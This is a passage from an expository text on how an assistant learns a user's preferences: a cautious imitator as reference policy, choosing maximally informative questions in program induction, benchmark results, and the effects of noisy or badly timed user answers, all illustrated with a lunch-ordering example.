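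Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator from the 2021 paper as the reference policy. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any program in the set gives it. The snow-day program, which would make strange actions more likely in a mixture, can then only lower probabilities, and this makes the learner ask more often. If the true policy is in the set, staying close to the cautious imitator guarantees staying at least as close to the person. They describe this as a change from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody yet knows how to approximate such an imitator with a large model. An ensemble of models might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the serious possibilities.

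### Choosing the most informative question

A learner that asks only about the decision in front of it may wait months before the candidate programs disagree in a useful way. It could instead ask a hypothetical question, such as "What would you order on a Friday if Monday had been a holiday?" Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, work out how to choose such questions when the target is a hidden program and an answer is the program's output for a chosen input.

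As in ROTE, a language model writes the candidate programs and supplies their starting weights. The learner excludes any that contradict the examples so far, and counts programs that agree on a fixed sample of inputs as one candidate. For each question, it computes the expected drop in uncertainty about the candidates. Since every program gives a definite answer, this equals the uncertainty about the answer. With the Friday rule at 0.8 and the counting rule at 0.2, the holiday question reduces uncertainty by 0.72 bits on average, and a question about an ordinary Friday doesn't reduce it at all. The learner asks the question with the largest expected drop, removes the candidates whose answer differs from the user's, and stops asking once one candidate has more than half the weight.

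If every answer is certain to carry at least γ bits, the number of questions is of order

(1/γ) × log₂(1/prior weight of the target)

The least information a question can yield is the amount carried by the answer the learner most expects. In the example, that answer has probability 0.8 and carries only 0.32 bits. A 12-bit program takes at most 12 questions if every answer yields at least one bit, and at most 23 if every answer yields at least half a bit. The learner can still stop at the wrong program if that program fits every answer so far and has more prior weight than the target. It also cannot distinguish programs that agree on every input in its sample, such as the Friday rule and the counting rule when the sample contains no holiday weeks.

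Chan and Cotterell tested the method on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 hidden Python functions, and compared it with letting the language model choose its own questions and decide when to stop. Olmo3-7B gained the most accuracy, going from 11 to 33 per cent correct when it started with ten examples. Qwen2.5-7B needed 10.5 fewer examples in total when it started with one. Five of the six models became more accurate, but Ministral-8B fell from 24 to 17 per cent with one starting example. The best result for any model was 42 per cent.

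The main benefit of choosing the most informative question was that it took fewer questions to reach about the same accuracy as other ways of choosing. The main weakness was an overconfident prior, as the leading candidate was right far less often than its weight implied. Between 34 and 63 per cent of runs ended on a wrong program, and in another 13 to 49 per cent no sampled program fitted the examples. The models were fairly small, and Chan and Cotterell expect stronger ones to narrow the gap. But an overconfident prior would be just as harmful in a lunch assistant, because the assistant would stop asking too early.

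### When the answer comes from a person

Chan and Cotterell assume that a hidden program always answers correctly about itself and that being asked doesn't change it. They leave noisy users to future work. If a user answers one question in ten wrongly, the chance of answering 12 questions without an error is 28 per cent, and a single error makes the learner discard the right candidate for good. If the learner allows for a noise rate, it avoids discarding the right candidate this way, but a yes-or-no answer then carries at most 0.53 bits, so it needs nearly twice as many questions. Repeating a question may not remove the errors, because a user's answers aren't independent.

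A harder problem is that the most informative question about behaviour may not help the learner infer preferences at all. Asking "What will you order on Friday?" doesn't separate the wish reading from the lapse reading, because the user will probably say "a burger" under both. Asking whether to block burgers on Fridays could separate them, but how useful that question is depends on assumptions about how people answer.

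Suppose the lapse reading has probability 0.53, and the right Friday lunch scores 1 and the wrong one 0. Ordering salad without asking scores 0.53 on average. If the user's answer matches the correct reading 88 per cent of the time, following it scores 0.88 on average, so asking adds 0.35. But if the user says what sounds healthy, choosing the block with probability 0.95 under the lapse reading and 0.80 under the wish reading, following the answer scores 0.60 and asking adds only 0.07. That gain may still justify asking once if the answer applies to fifty Fridays, but probably not every week.

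This calculation also suggests that the assistant should weigh the value of a better lunch against the nuisance of a question, rather than just maximise information. An assistant that maximises information might ask about beetroot because it is very unsure whether the user likes it, even if the canteen never serves any and the answer wouldn't improve lunch.

The timing of questions also matters, because the cautious imitator's guarantees are relative to the person who answers its questions. If the assistant asks at noon on Friday, when the user can smell the grill, it will learn to order burgers, but if it asks on Monday morning and the user says "salad", it will learn to order salad. Both count as successful imitation under the theorems, so the designer partly chooses which of the user's preferences the assistant will serve by choosing when it asks.
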